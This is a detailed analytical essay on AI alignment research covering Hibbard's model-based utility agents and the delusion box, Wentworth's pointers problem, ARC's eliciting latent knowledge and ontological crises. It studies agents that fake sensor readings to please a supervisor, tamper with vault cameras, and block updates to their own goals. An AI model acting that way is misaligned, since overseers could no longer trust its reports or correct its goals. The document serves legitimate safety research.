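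In the second case, the designers know something about the environment, but it is too complex and changeable for them to program a model of it. Hibbard puts the physical world in this category. The designers can still describe what the agent should care about, such as a particular person, a company's debts, a country's inflation rate or the concentration of a pollutant. A description of a person might include a name and address, a physical description, pictures and recordings. The designers put these specifications in the utility function at the start, and the agent binds them to structures in its model once it has learned one. Hibbard thinks people do something similar when they learn a model of the world and attach their motives to parts of it, such as their mothers. He doesn't specify the matching algorithms but assumes they will be available. If nothing in the model fits a specification,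 the agent either fails or keeps learning in the hope of finding a match.

In the third case the designers know nothing about the environment, so they can't define a model-based utility function. Hibbard argues that other kinds of goals also require prior knowledge. Even the designers of a reinforcement learner assume that the environment will give it accurate information about what it ought to do, which he regards as significant knowledge. The designers of a goal-seeker have to decide which observations will count as success, and they can't do that sensibly without knowing something about the environment.

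This is a fair reply for the third case, but reinforcement learning has an advantage in the second. A person giving rewards can judge what the agent has done after seeing it, whereas someone writing a specification has to describe success beforehand. Everitt and Hutter call having to specify the utility function by hand the main drawback of utility agents. They think this may be especially hard for vague goals such as making humans happy. It may also be very hard when the designers can't interpret the agent's internal states, as with a neural network, because the utility function takes those states as its input. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems.

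### Can an agent compute it?

In the journal paper, Hibbard showed that an agent can compute its model-based utility in finite time if it can find a model, exact or approximate, and if the algorithm that matches the specifications to the model halts even when it finds no match. The agent can then compute the sum over state histories, because a finite model running for a finite time has only finitely many of them.

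He suggested approximating the most probable program by searching only programs up to some fixed length. The conference paper's proof showed that such a limit need not exclude the best program, because the best program is never longer than one that lists the observations.

That proof uses priors of 4^−|q| instead of 2^−|q|. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so with priors of 2^−n, the priors for each length would add up to 1 and the total over all lengths would be infinite. With priors of 4^−n, the priors for length n add up to 2^−n, and the total is 1. The book returns to 2^−|q| by using a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another, which also keeps the total from exceeding 1. The bound on length holds with either prior.

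The proof relies on choosing a single program. The book also gives a formula that averages over all finite programs, as Hutter's agent does over a larger class. An agent could approximate that average as closely as it liked, but could not compute it exactly in finite time, because the sum has infinitely many terms.

A finite search can still take too long to be practical. If the tank agent reads its gauge once a minute for an hour, listing the 60 readings takes at least 60 bits, and there are about 2.3 × 10^18 programs of up to 60 bits. A computer that checked a billion programs every second would need about 73 years, and each further reading would double the time.

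A real agent would have to use one of the existing algorithms for learning Markov decision processes or dynamic Bayesian networks, and accept a good model instead of the best one. Any errors in that model become errors in the utility function. In a 2013 note, Hibbard says that an agent with an inaccurate model will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading. If he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he writes, he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

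## Does an agent with such a utility function leave the delusion box alone?

Hibbard argued that an agent with a model-based utility function would not use the delusion box in either of two small example worlds. His argument holds in the first world, but in the second the agent has a reason to look at the real world only one step in every four, and it loses nothing by using the box the rest of the time.

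### A world that cycles through seven states

The first world has three variables, s, r and v, each either true or false. They change at every step according to three rules:

- **s** becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true at the previous step, and false otherwise. One time in a hundred, at random, it takes the opposite value instead.
- **r** takes the value that s had at the previous step.
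- **v** takes the value that r had at the previous step.

Without the random flips, the world repeats the same seven states:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | true | false | true | true | true | false | false |
| r | false | true | false | true | true | true | false |
| v | false | false | true | false | true | true | true |

A flip usually moves the world to a different point in the cycle. It can also lead to an eighth state, in which all three variables are false until the next flip.

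The agent has two sensors, one for s and one for v. Each of its actions has four parts. One part, a, is a guess. Another, b, switches the box on, and the last two set what the sensors show while the box is on. Nothing the agent does affects s, r or v.

During a training period, the agent learns how this world behaves. Two true-or-false sensors have only four possible combinations of readings, so their readings alone can't represent a seven-step cycle. If the agent switches the box on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle has usually continued while the box was on, so the world must have a memory that the sensors don't show. Hibbard wrote a short program that tried 1,458 simple combinations of rules, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. He argues that with enough training the agent will almost certainly learn them, along with the 1 per cent flip rate.

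The mature utility function then takes over. It gives 1 when the agent's guess equals the variable that neither sensor shows, and 0 otherwise. In the learned model, that variable is r.

Hibbard writes in his book that an agent with the box off will guess r correctly 99 per cent of the time, but his own equations give 100 per cent. r equals the value of s one step earlier, and the agent read s from its sensor at that step. A flip makes no difference because it changes s before the agent reads it. The 99 per cent figure fits an agent that has missed only the latest reading, since it has to calculate s from the earlier values of r and v, and a flip makes the answer wrong one time in a hundred.

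An agent that stays blind for longer can keep counting through the cycle, but it can't see the flips that throw its count off. Each missed flip reverses the correct answer at some later steps and not at others. The pattern of reversals follows the same rules as the world itself, so it also repeats every seven steps, and four of the seven are reversals. After seven blind steps, there have therefore been four occasions when a flip would affect the current guess, and after 70 there have been 40. Two reversals cancel out, so the guess is right if an even number of those flips happened. With n occasions, the probability of an even number is

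(1 + 0.98^n) / 2

Hibbard doesn't work out the decline, but it follows from his equations:

| Blind steps | Occasions that matter (n) | Probability of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.96 |
| 70 | 40 | 0.72 |
| 350 | 200 | 0.51 |

According to the book, a blind agent is right half the time, but its accuracy is much higher just after it switches on the box and only eventually approaches half.

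Even with these corrections, the agent leaves the box off at every step, as Hibbard claimed. If it looks, it will know the next value of r for certain. If it doesn't, it can be at most 99 per cent sure, and the box offers no benefit to make up for this. But using the box for one step lowers the agent's utility at the next step by only 0.01, so the agent would use a box that offered some other benefit greater than that.

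### A world that tosses a coin every four steps

In the second world, the agent has to predict a variable, s, that it can observe. The variable keeps its value for four steps, and then a fair coin flip sets its next value. The other two variables only count the steps. The agent has one sensor, which shows s when the delusion box is off and whatever the agent has programmed when it is on. The agent's utility is 1 if its guess from the previous step equals the current value of s.

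Hibbard calculates that an agent with the box off will score (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875 on average, because it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance of being right on the fourth. An agent that always keeps the box on has an even chance at every step, so it averages 0.5.

The figure of 0.875 applies if the agent sees the current value of s before it guesses the next one. In Hibbard's general framework, the agent chooses its action before it gets its observation, so its latest reading is two steps older than the value it has to predict. Half the time, a coin toss happens between the two. With this timing, the honest agent scores (2 + 2 × 0.5) / 4, or 0.75, still well above 0.5.

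The designer could have defined the goal on observations, scoring the agent's guess against the sensor reading instead of against s. The agent could then guess "true", program the box to show "true" at the next step, and be right every time.

| What the guess has to match | Box always off | Box always on |
|---|---|---|
| The variable s in the agent's model | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| The sensor reading | 0.75 | 1.0 |

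The two agents have the same world, sensor and box, and they do equally well without the box. Defining the goal on the model reverses which is better, using the box or leaving it alone.

But this doesn't show that the agent will leave the box alone. Since s stays the same for four steps, the agent needs only the first reading after each coin toss. An agent that takes that reading and uses the box for the next three steps also scores 0.75, and would still match the honest agent if the timing gave 0.875.

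Hibbard compares the honest agent only with one that "keeps" the box on, and concludes that the agent won't deceive itself. His calculation shows that it won't stay blind permanently. But between coin tosses, using the box and leaving it off are worth exactly the same, and his equations don't specify which action the agent takes in a tie. He adds a rule that agents that can rewrite their own code make no change unless it is a strict improvement, but he has no such rule for the box.

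### When is a reading worth having?

Hibbard gives a general reason for both results. He says that to maximise utility, the agents need to "sharpen the probabilities" they assign to their models' hidden states, and that they can do so only by continuing to observe.

Probabilities closer to 0 or 1 raise expected utility in his two worlds because utility in both depends on guessing correctly. Suppose an agent that has been blind for 70 steps assigns a probability of 0.72 to r being true. It guesses "true" and expects a utility of 0.72. If it could learn the value of r before guessing, it would be right every time and expect a utility of 1.

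Without the guess, utility would be 1 whenever r is true, whatever the agent does. The agent would then expect 0.72 whether it looks or uses the box, just as the tank agent expected 0.84 from either a real or a faked reading.

New evidence may raise or lower the agent's probability that r is true, but on average the agent expects that probability to stay the same. An agent that can't act on what it learns therefore expects the same utility whether its probabilities are sharp or vague. A reading has value only if at least one possible result would change the agent's later actions.

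Most goals people would give a machine are not guessing games. Hibbard's example of a more realistic goal is a utility of 1 when a man called John Smith is healthy. An agent with this goal has a reason to check on Smith if the result might change his treatment, but not if it can't help him or would give him the same medicine anyway.

The water tank agent can illustrate the different cases, with the same probabilities and utilities as before but no wear on the pump. It takes one reading, which may be real or faked, and then decides whether to order a repair. The probability that the pump is sound starts at 0.8, and a real reading moves it to 0.97 or 0.31.

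| Repairs | Expected utility after a real reading | Expected utility after a faked reading |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Free | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Cost 0.1 of utility | 0.94 | 0.88 |

If repairs are impossible, the agent can't act on the reading. If they are free, it will order one whatever the gauge shows. The reading affects its decision only in the third case, where repairs are possible but cost money. The agent then orders a repair if a real reading is "low" and saves the money if it is "full". An agent with a faked reading has to decide without that information, and its best choice is to pay for a repair that the pump probably doesn't need. With these numbers, a real reading is useful only if a repair costs between about 0.02 and 0.50.

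A weaker claim does hold generally. If the agent's utility depends on the states of a fixed model rather than on the readings, and if looking does not itself reduce utility, the agent will never expect to do worse by looking than by using the box, because it can always act as though it hadn't looked. Defining the goal on the model therefore removes the incentive that Ring and Orseau described. Whether the agent also has a positive reason to look depends on the world and on what the agent can do in it.

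Besides the argument about sharpening, the book contains a better version. Hibbard writes that agents will avoid actions that reduce their ability to observe, because those actions make them worse at predicting and so at choosing. This correctly makes the value of observing depend on choice, but it assumes that the choice always depends on what the agent sees.

Hibbard also compares these agents to a person who turns down an addictive drug. In a 2013 note, he says he avoids becoming an addict because the drug would change his future motives, so that he would stop valuing his health and his wife. That is a reason for an agent to protect its goals, but the delusion box in the two toy worlds only hides the world from the agent and leaves its goals unchanged.

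### Predictable worlds and mistaken models

Hibbard recognised one exception to his argument. In a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything without observing it, so it places no extra value on observations. If the flips in his first world never happened, an agent that knew its place in the cycle could leave the box on forever and still guess r correctly every time.

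He thinks this exception doesn't matter in practice because, according to the Hibbard book, our universe is "fundamentally stochastic" and no agent can predict it perfectly. But the relevant question is whether the agent is uncertain about something that affects its decisions, and randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. His second world is random, yet three out of four readings there are useless. The tank agent with free repairs also lives in a random world and has no use for any reading. An agent in a deterministic world would still need to look if it didn't yet know the current state. In the first world without flips, for example, it would need two readings to find its place in the cycle.

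An agent that uses the delusion box when there is nothing left to learn does no harm, provided its model is right. It also isn't deceiving itself in Ring and Orseau's sense, because it gains nothing from the false observations.

A wrong model makes the same indifference dangerous. If the agent in the first world trains for only 70 steps, there is a 49 per cent chance (0.99^70) that it sees no flip, and the best program for its history is then the seven-step cycle without flips. The agent expects to guess correctly forever, whether the box is on or off. If it happens to leave the box on, its accuracy will fall to about 0.72 after another 70 steps and eventually to 0.5, while its forecast stays at 1. If it leaves the box off, it will see the first flip and can correct its model. Hibbard avoids this problem by assuming that the training period is long enough.

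Acting on a single program makes the agent more vulnerable. An agent that averaged over many programs would give some weight to the ones with flips, so looking would be worth slightly more to it than using the box, and that would break the tie. An agent that uses only the most probable program plans as if that program were certainly true, so it sees no value in checking it. Hibbard's earlier suggestion that a mature agent should keep part of its training utility function would help, because an agent rewarded for learning has a reason to look even when it expects no surprises.

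The agent's model of the box could also be wrong. Hibbard points out that the flips might, by coincidence, happen mostly at steps when the agent had set its guess to "true". The agent could then learn a model in which its guess affects s. Similarly, if the pump happened to be working whenever the tank agent programmed the gauge to read "full", the agent might conclude that programming the gauge keeps the pump working. It would then use the box constantly. In the book, Hibbard argues that a longer training period makes such coincidences increasingly unlikely.

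Members of the online forum LessWrong discussed the same problem in 2012 and 2013. In *Universal agents and utility functions* (2012), Heinisch replaced the rewards in AIXI with a utility function over the agent's whole history. One reader replied that it would still be hard to teach a machine the difference between real and apparent utility when it has only sensory data. In *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012), Mennen suggested scoring the possible environment programs together with the agent's actions. Mennen's agent considers every program that fits its history, while Hibbard's considers only the best one. Mennen wrote that this design carried "no danger of the agent wireheading".

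The next attempt at the problem, Heinisch's *Save the princess* (2013), was a proof. It begins by showing that any set of utility functions for particular environments, such as Mennen's, can be converted into a single function of the history that produces the same behaviour. The dispute therefore isn't about whether a goal may be a function of the history. Hibbard's goals are too, and they avoid the delusion box because of how they use the history.

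Heinisch then proved that an agent with a "well-specified" utility function does not choose to build a delusion box. The proof assumes that the designers can identify every environment in which a certain action builds a box, and that they set the utilities there accordingly. Designers who could do this would have little need for the theorem. Heinisch's own example shows how easily a designer could miss such an environment. The designers give high utility to a sequence of events that they expect to end in the rescue of a damsel in distress, but the agent is much more likely to save a princess by playing Super Mario.

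Hibbard's design requires less of the designers because the agent finds out for itself what the box does, but it depends more on the learned model. A reader of Heinisch's post raised a difficulty that applies to both designs. A real agent would have to use approximate models of a world at least as complex as itself. It would choose models that predicted its sensory inputs well, and there is no reason to expect those models to predict utilities well too.

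### Could the agent steer what it learns?

The journal paper uses the same symbol, h, for the history from which the agent infers its model and for the possible future histories that it scores. Taken literally, this notation means the agent infers a new model from each possible future and uses that model to score that future. It could therefore prefer futures that would lead it to infer a model that gives them higher scores.

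The tank agent might have two candidate programs. In the first, the pump works and the gauge reads "full" nine times in ten. In the second, the pump is broken and the gauge reads "full" one time in ten. The evidence so far favours the first by 3 to 2, so the agent adopts it. The agent cannot make repairs, but it can either look at the gauge or use the delusion box.

The agent's current model gives a 0.1 probability that a real reading would be "low". A low reading would multiply the weights of the two programs by 0.1 and 0.9, changing them from 3 and 2 to 0.3 and 1.8. The agent would then switch to the second program and assign itself a utility of 0.2. Looking therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.92. If the agent uses the box, it will learn nothing and keep its current model, which gives a utility of 1. It prefers the box because the box prevents a reading that could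 lower its utility, and this is self-delusion even though its utility depends entirely on a model.

In a conference paper later in 2012, Hibbard used separate symbols for the two histories, as the book does, so that the model stays fixed while the agent scores imagined futures. In the example, looking and using the box are now both worth 1, so the agent no longer has a reason to avoid bad news. Averaging over both programs would also solve the problem, because the agent would expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 whether it looked or not.

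An agent that plans as though its model will never change has no motive to protect a flattering model, but it also has no motive to look for a better one. In the example, it is certain that the pump is sound, so it sees no point in checking. The Hibbard conference paper proposes that the agent should infer a new model periodically, perhaps at every step, as a fixed part of its program rather than by choice. The new model would then take bad news into account, but only if the agent happened to observe it.

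An agent built this way also makes plans it may later abandon. Heinisch raised this problem in 2012 for an agent that judges the future by its present goals but knows those goals will change. Such an agent prepares for opportunities it predictably won't take.

An agent that understood its program was going to replace its model and utility function might try to prevent this. Hibbard concedes in his book that the agent could calculate that removing the updates would increase its current utility. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studied this kind of problem and described an agent that gains no utility from either blocking or encouraging a change of goals.

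## How does the agent find what we meant in a model it wrote itself?

Each calculation so far has assumed that the agent knows which variable in its model stands for the pump. The designer can't point to that variable, because the agent writes its model after the designer has finished. So Hibbard has the designer write a specification in advance, and the agent later binds it to part of its model. The identification problem is how to ensure that the agent binds the specification to the part that represents what the designer meant.

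In his book, Hibbard writes that agents will learn their own models of the environment, while designers will express what they want in terms of their own understanding of it. Nothing guarantees that an agent's model will match the designers' understanding.

### Descriptions written in advance

In the first toy world, the designer describes the variable to guess as "the environment variable that is not observed in observation variables o or p", where o and p are the two sensors. Hibbard notes that his goal about John Smith would require the agent to recognise both John Smith and his health.

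In the toy world, Hibbard reads the learned model himself and sees that the description fits the variable r. For real agents, he assumes suitable matching algorithms. His proof that an agent can compute its utility requires only that these algorithms halt, so it would also hold for one that matched every description to the first variable in the model.

Hibbard mentions that binding can fail if the learned model contains no unobserved variable or contains several. But it can also fail if the description fits exactly one variable and that variable isn't the one the designer meant. The agent would then continue without detecting the error.

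### Four models of one world

The first toy world has three true-or-false variables, s, r and v, and s flips at random one time in a hundred. The sensors show only s and v, so the designer means r.

An agent could predict this world just as well without a variable for r. Since r is the value s had one step ago and v is the value it had two steps ago, a model could include only s and its recent values. In that model, s would be true if exactly one of the values of s two and three steps ago was true, with the same 1 per cent chance of a flip. Another model could keep s and v but replace r with a variable w, which is true when exactly one of r and v is true. A third could number the world's eight possible states and list the probabilities of moving between them.

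These three models and Hibbard's own give every sequence of readings the same probability, but his description matches something different in each:

| Variables in the model | What "the unobserved variable" matches | How to find r |
|---|---|---|
| s, r and v | r | It is r |
| s and its recent values | Nothing | It is the previous value of s |
| s, v and w | w | It is true when exactly one of v and w is true |
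| A state number from 1 to 8 | The state number | It is true in four of the eight states |

An agent whose model has only s finds no match. More learning won't help, because its predictions are already as good as they can be. If the model uses the numbered states, its only unobserved variable is the state number, and a true-or-false guess can't equal a number from 1 to 8.

The model with w is more dangerous. The agent can work out w from its last two readings of s, so it guesses w correctly at every step and always gets a utility of 1. The designer wanted it to guess r, which equals w only when v is false. That is the case in four of the world's eight states, and the random flips make all eight equally common in the long run, so the agent's guess matches r only half the time.

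A better matching algorithm could also search for r among combinations of variables, but it would find too many candidates. Eight states allow 256 different true-or-false properties, one for each set of states in which the property could hold. The two sensor readings determine 16 of these, and r is one of the 240 that remain unobserved.

The four models make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the others. Hibbard's agent chooses the shortest, and it arrives at r because of the language he has it use for models. In that language, a rule can refer only to the previous step, and every logical operation makes the program longer. His model needs one such operation for the world's rules, and the model with w needs three. If rules could refer back several steps, the model with only s would probably be the shortest, because it describes the world with one rule instead of three.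 The agent would then choose a model in which the description matches nothing.

The second toy world shows how a description can match more variables than intended. Its only sensor shows s, so "the unobserved variable" fits both r and v, which count the steps between coin tosses. Both follow fixed rules, so an agent that bound its goal to either one could always guess correctly by counting, and would lose nothing by leaving the delusion box on.

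### Better predictions from less familiar parts

A result in Hibbard's book covers programs that always settle into the same set of recurring states. If the agent keeps choosing such a program as its history grows, the program must produce every short sequence of actions and observations as often as the true program does. Hibbard concludes that the two will "behave very similarly". The result doesn't establish which variables the chosen program uses to produce these sequences.

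A preference for short programs may even make a model less likely to contain familiar variables. Hibbard describes the search for short programs as an agent's way of learning scientific laws, because a program can state a law once and apply it everywhere. A model learned this way might have general rules for how cells divide and how blood carries oxygen, and could use them to predict John Smith's temperature next week without having a variable for his health. His health would be some property of millions of variables, and the matching algorithm would have to identify that property.

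A person could not easily check the result. Hibbard compares asking people to understand a future AI's model of society to asking them to find the square root of a billion-digit number in their heads. His book's method for deriving goals from human values puts questions to modelled people, so it doesn't rely on anyone to inspect the model.

### The inspector's log

Designers could use examples instead of a description. Suppose an inspector visits the pump every week and writes "sound" or "broken" in a log. The designer tells the agent to bind its goal to whatever part of its model best agrees with the log. The inspector judges the pump by its noise and is wrong on 5 of 100 visits.

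The agent's model has a variable for the pump's condition, which agrees with 95 of the 100 entries. If the agent has also learned how the inspector judges pumps, the model has another variable for what the inspector will write, which agrees with all 100.

Suppose the agent compares these candidates as it compares models, by accuracy and length. At an assumed error rate of 5 per cent, the pump variable gives the log a probability of 0.95^95 × 0.05^5, or about 2^−29. The inspector variable gives it a probability of 1. The agent will therefore bind its goal to the inspector's opinion unless that variable takes about 29 more bits to describe than the pump variable. With 1,000 visits and 50 errors, this threshold rises to about 286 bits, so collecting more examples of the same kind makes the wrong binding more likely.

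This kind of mistake can bring back the incentive to use the delusion box. Suppose a supervisor sees only the gauge readings and can't tell when the agent has programmed one. As before, the pump is sound with probability 0.8, and utility is 1 for a sound pump and 0.2 for a broken one. The table compares an agent whose goal concerns the pump with one whose goal concerns the supervisor's belief about the pump:

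| What the agent does | Goal bound to the pump | Goal bound to the supervisor's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a real reading | 0.84 on average | 0.84 on average |
| Programs the gauge to read "full" | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The second agent gains 0.14 by faking the reading. Its utility function still fits Hibbard's definition, because it depends on the inferred state of a variable in the learned model, in this case what someone believes.

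The same thing could happen with John Smith. A hospital's agent would read medical records every day but never observe anyone's health directly. In the agent's model, a record that reads "healthy" might be the clearest match for the description, and it would be easier to change than his health.

### Hibbard's replies

Hibbard expected designers to make valid assumptions about their agents' environments and to write specifications flexible enough to find a match. Designers know a lot about the physical world, but Hibbard knew everything about the toy world, because he wrote its rules, and his description would still fail with three of the four models. He would need to know how the agent's model represents the world. Flexibility helps only up to a point, because a looser description is less likely to match nothing but more likely to match several things.

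He also pointed to active research on recognising people and objects from descriptions and recordings, and progress over the next few years supported his optimism. By 2015, Hibbard could cite systems that beat people at some tests of face recognition, a Microsoft system that recognised thousands of kinds of objects, and a Google system that wrote captions for images. He imagined extending this work until a machine associated the word "chair" with the sight of chairs, sitting on them and building them.

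Such progress makes it much less likely that an agent's model will have nothing that represents "chair" or "John Smith". But an image recogniser takes observations as input, so an agent that used one directly as its goal would have an observation-based utility function, which it could satisfy with a picture of John Smith looking well. For binding, the recogniser would have to work on the hidden states of the agent's model, which people can't label directly. A machine that converses well may have learned exactly what people mean by "healthy", but its designers would still have to make its goal depend on that part of what it has learned.

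The remaining reply is that people already attach their motives to things in their models, such as their mothers. Hibbard's book mentions a finding that could support this, though he uses it for a different point. Some neurons in monkeys fire when the monkey rips paper, when it sees a person rip paper, and when it hears paper ripping. These neurons seem to represent the event itself rather than any one sight or sound.

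This suggests that a learner's model can have parts that stand for things in the world, and that the learner's motives can attach to those parts. It doesn't show that someone else can choose the attachment in advance. Nobody specifies a child's love of its mother before the child is born, so the child's attachment can't fail to match a designer's intention. People also learn words from other people with similar brains, who can correct them when they use a word wrongly. An agent that learned in a very different way might not have this advantage.

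### The pointers problem

People sometimes care about things that don't exist. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth asks what a machine should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy. The machine can't make ghosts happy, and being made to believe that the ghosts are happy isn't what the person wants.

Wentworth represents a person as an agent that has a probabilistic model of the world and maximises expected utility. Most of the model's variables are latent, meaning the person infers them and never observes them directly. People care about latent variables such as trees, cars and other people, not about the light that reaches their eyes. They also care about the real values of these variables, not their own estimates. For example, someone might want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even if they never find out.

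Wentworth defines the pointers problem as the question of which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what it means for them to correspond. Hibbard has the agent look for a match to a written description, while Wentworth asks what the description refers to, so the match may fail because of the human concept. For example, if ghosts don't exist, improving the agent's model won't give it a variable that corresponds to the person's concept of a ghost.

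If the machine uses the person's model, it may make the same bad predictions as the person, but if it uses a better model of its own, some of the things the person cares about may have no definition in it.

Wentworth considers several ways for a machine to learn what someone values, including showing the person pictures from different possible worlds and asking for a ranking. A genocide in a distant country might not appear in the pictures, or might appear only in news photographs of mass graves. If the person ranks the worlds with those photographs low, the machine could learn that the person prefers genocides to stay out of the news. Like the agent with the inspector's log, it would have tied its goal to a person's judgement of the situation instead of the situation itself.

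Another option is to describe the machine's possible actions and have the person rank those. The person would need enough computing power to work out the consequences and an accurate enough model to get them right. The model would also have to include the actions, and Wentworth points out that a premodern thinker's model might not have included even the idea of genetic engineering. The machine could also watch how the person behaves, but behaviour depends only on the person's estimates, and it reveals nothing about how much the person values the happiness of people their choices will never affect.

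Wentworth's essay explains why better recognition isn't enough, though it doesn't offer a solution. Even a machine that knew everything about the world would need a rule for translating concepts from one model to another, including concepts that have no counterpart.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a report on a related problem. ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which it considered closely related to "ontology identification". A model's ontology is the set of things it treats as existing, and identifying it means working out how those things relate to the ones people talk about.

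In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that runs a vault containing a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a sequence whose video looks good. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera and still produce a video that looks good.

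The designers could add more cameras, but a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool all of them, and Christiano and colleagues consider it dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it. Instead, they want to train a "reporter" that uses the AI's internal workings to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter would do what Hibbard's matching algorithm was supposed to do. They suggest that honest answers to even a narrow set of questions might be enough to define an acceptable utility function for a very powerful AI.

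They test the idea on a simple case in which the AI and the people both reason with networks of variables. A person's network has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The AI's network has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A reporter they call the direct translator can translate between the two by checking each point until it finds the diamond. This is easy because the AI's variables already record diamonds. If they recorded only atoms, the reporter would also have to know which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond, just as finding health in a model made of cells would require a definition of health.

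Another reporter, the human simulator, answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video and the sequence of actions. The designers might train a reporter on cases that people can understand, in which a weak AI controls the vault and any tampering is obvious. Both reporters would answer correctly in all of these cases. They would disagree only when a stronger AI tampered in a way that people couldn't detect, and those are the cases the designers care about. If people mislabelled any of the training cases, the human simulator would fit the labels better, as the inspector variable did.

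Christiano and colleagues argue only that training might produce the human simulator. They want a method that works even in the worst case, so that possibility is enough for them to reject binding from examples. Their argument succeeds by that standard, but it doesn't show how often the method would fail in practice.

A reader's comment on a LessWrong post, *implications of automated ontology identification*, makes a more general version of the argument. Suppose two situations have the same labelled easy cases, but the right answer to some harder question is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. A method that must never wrongly answer "yes" has to answer "no" in both. Such a method can be safe, but it can't answer every question correctly from a limited set of examples.

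The designers need another assumption to choose between the reporters, and a preference for simple ones is an obvious one to try. In the small model of the tank, a direct translator only has to read one variable, which is much simpler than working out what a supervisor would think. But if an AI's model is very large and unlike ours, translating it may be more complicated than imitating a person's judgement. The preference for simplicity might then favour the human simulator.

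*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) extends this approach to language models, as a way to oversee systems that know more than their supervisors. It also discusses two methods meant to improve human judgement: giving graders AI assistants and having AIs debate in front of judges. Eliciting latent knowledge is instead meant to get the answer from the model itself.

### What must two good models share?

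Binding would be much easier if different learners tended to form the same concepts, and Wentworth thinks they sometimes do. The pattern people call a tree occurs in many places, so someone who examines one tree learns something about the others. He argues that an alien or an AI with a completely different model could notice this too, because the pattern would also help it make predictions. The idea that many kinds of learners will arrive at the same high-level concepts is called the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth discussed in the interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (Filan, 2022). As the ghost example shows, he doesn't expect it to hold for every human concept.

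The toy world gives some support to this idea. Only one of the four models has r as a variable, but r can be recovered from all of them because the next reading of v will equal the current value of r. A model therefore can't predict v accurately unless it distinguishes between the two possible values of r.

A similar argument applies to the tank. In normal weather, the gauge reads "full" with probability 0.9 if the pump is sound and 0.1 if it is broken. If a model gives the next reading a 0.74 probability of being "full", the model implies a 0.8 probability that the pump is sound, whether or not it has a variable for the pump. Anyone who knows how the gauge behaves in each case can calculate either probability from the other.

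Accurate models only have to share the distinctions that affect their predictions. Suppose a tank's gauge can jam so that it reads "full" nine times in ten, whether or not the tank is full. In normal weather, a jammed gauge and a sound pump give the same readings, so an agent could represent them with a single variable. It would learn the difference in a drought, when a sound pump fills the tank only half the time but a jammed gauge still reads "full" just as often. Camera images would never give an AI a reason to distinguish a diamond from a copy that looks exactly like it.

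John Smith's health is probably more like the pump than the diamond. It affects his temperature, his appetite, how far he can walk and what he tells his doctor, so an agent that predicts all of these well must have learned a lot about it. But these connections hold because nobody is interfering with them. An agent that can control the thermometer, the records and what the doctor hears can make a sick man's readings match a healthy man's. Its goal then depends on whether it has linked the word "healthy" to the man's condition or to the readings.

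## What happens to the goal when the agent's model changes?

An agent whose goal is matched to the right part of its model may later replace that model. *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (Wei Dai, 2012) describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot models the world as everyday solid objects, which its utility function takes as input. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The utility function is written for objects with shapes and colours, so it returns an error when it receives particles, and the robot crashes.

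The coins are still on the floor, and the new model is more accurate than the old one. The robot fails only because nothing connects its goal to the new model. An agent that learned physics for itself could fail the same way without a prankster.

The term "ontological crisis" comes from Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all.

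A crash is fairly safe because the owner will notice it. According to LessWrong's reference page *Ontological Crisis*, an agent might instead re-evaluate its preferences after its model changes, and the new preferences could go undetected until they caused harm.

An agent whose utility depends only on its observations never has this problem, because its observations keep the same form whatever model it uses. De Blanc rejected that solution, arguing that a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes designers want in the world, and that the agent may manipulate whatever produces the signal. Hibbard gave much the same reason for his own proposal a few months later.

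### Translating between two models

De Blanc starts with a model that the programmers wrote and understand, so they can assign a utility to each of its states by hand. He then looks for a systematic way to translate those utilities to a second model that the agent comes to believe.

Both models have a finite number of hidden states, like the three-variable model of the water tank. A table T^x gives the probabilities of moving between states under action x, and a table A gives the probabilities of the sensor readings in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Both models have the same actions and possible readings.

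A map, φ, translates each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities. If φ assigns probability 0.7 to an old state with utility 1 and probability 0.3 to an old state with utility 0, the new state's utility is 0.7.

De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the labels of their states. It should match models with identical structure exactly, and models with nearly identical structure almost exactly. He therefore added a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones, and looked for the pair of maps that best allowed each model to stand in for the other.

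To predict an action's effect in the new model, the agent can translate the current state into the old model with φ, apply the action there, and translate the result back with ψ. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and each model should also predict the other's sensor readings.

De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, this is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all outcomes. It is zero if the two are the same, and infinite if q rules out something that p allows. If D is the total divergence between two tables, the agent chooses φ and ψ to minimise

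Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

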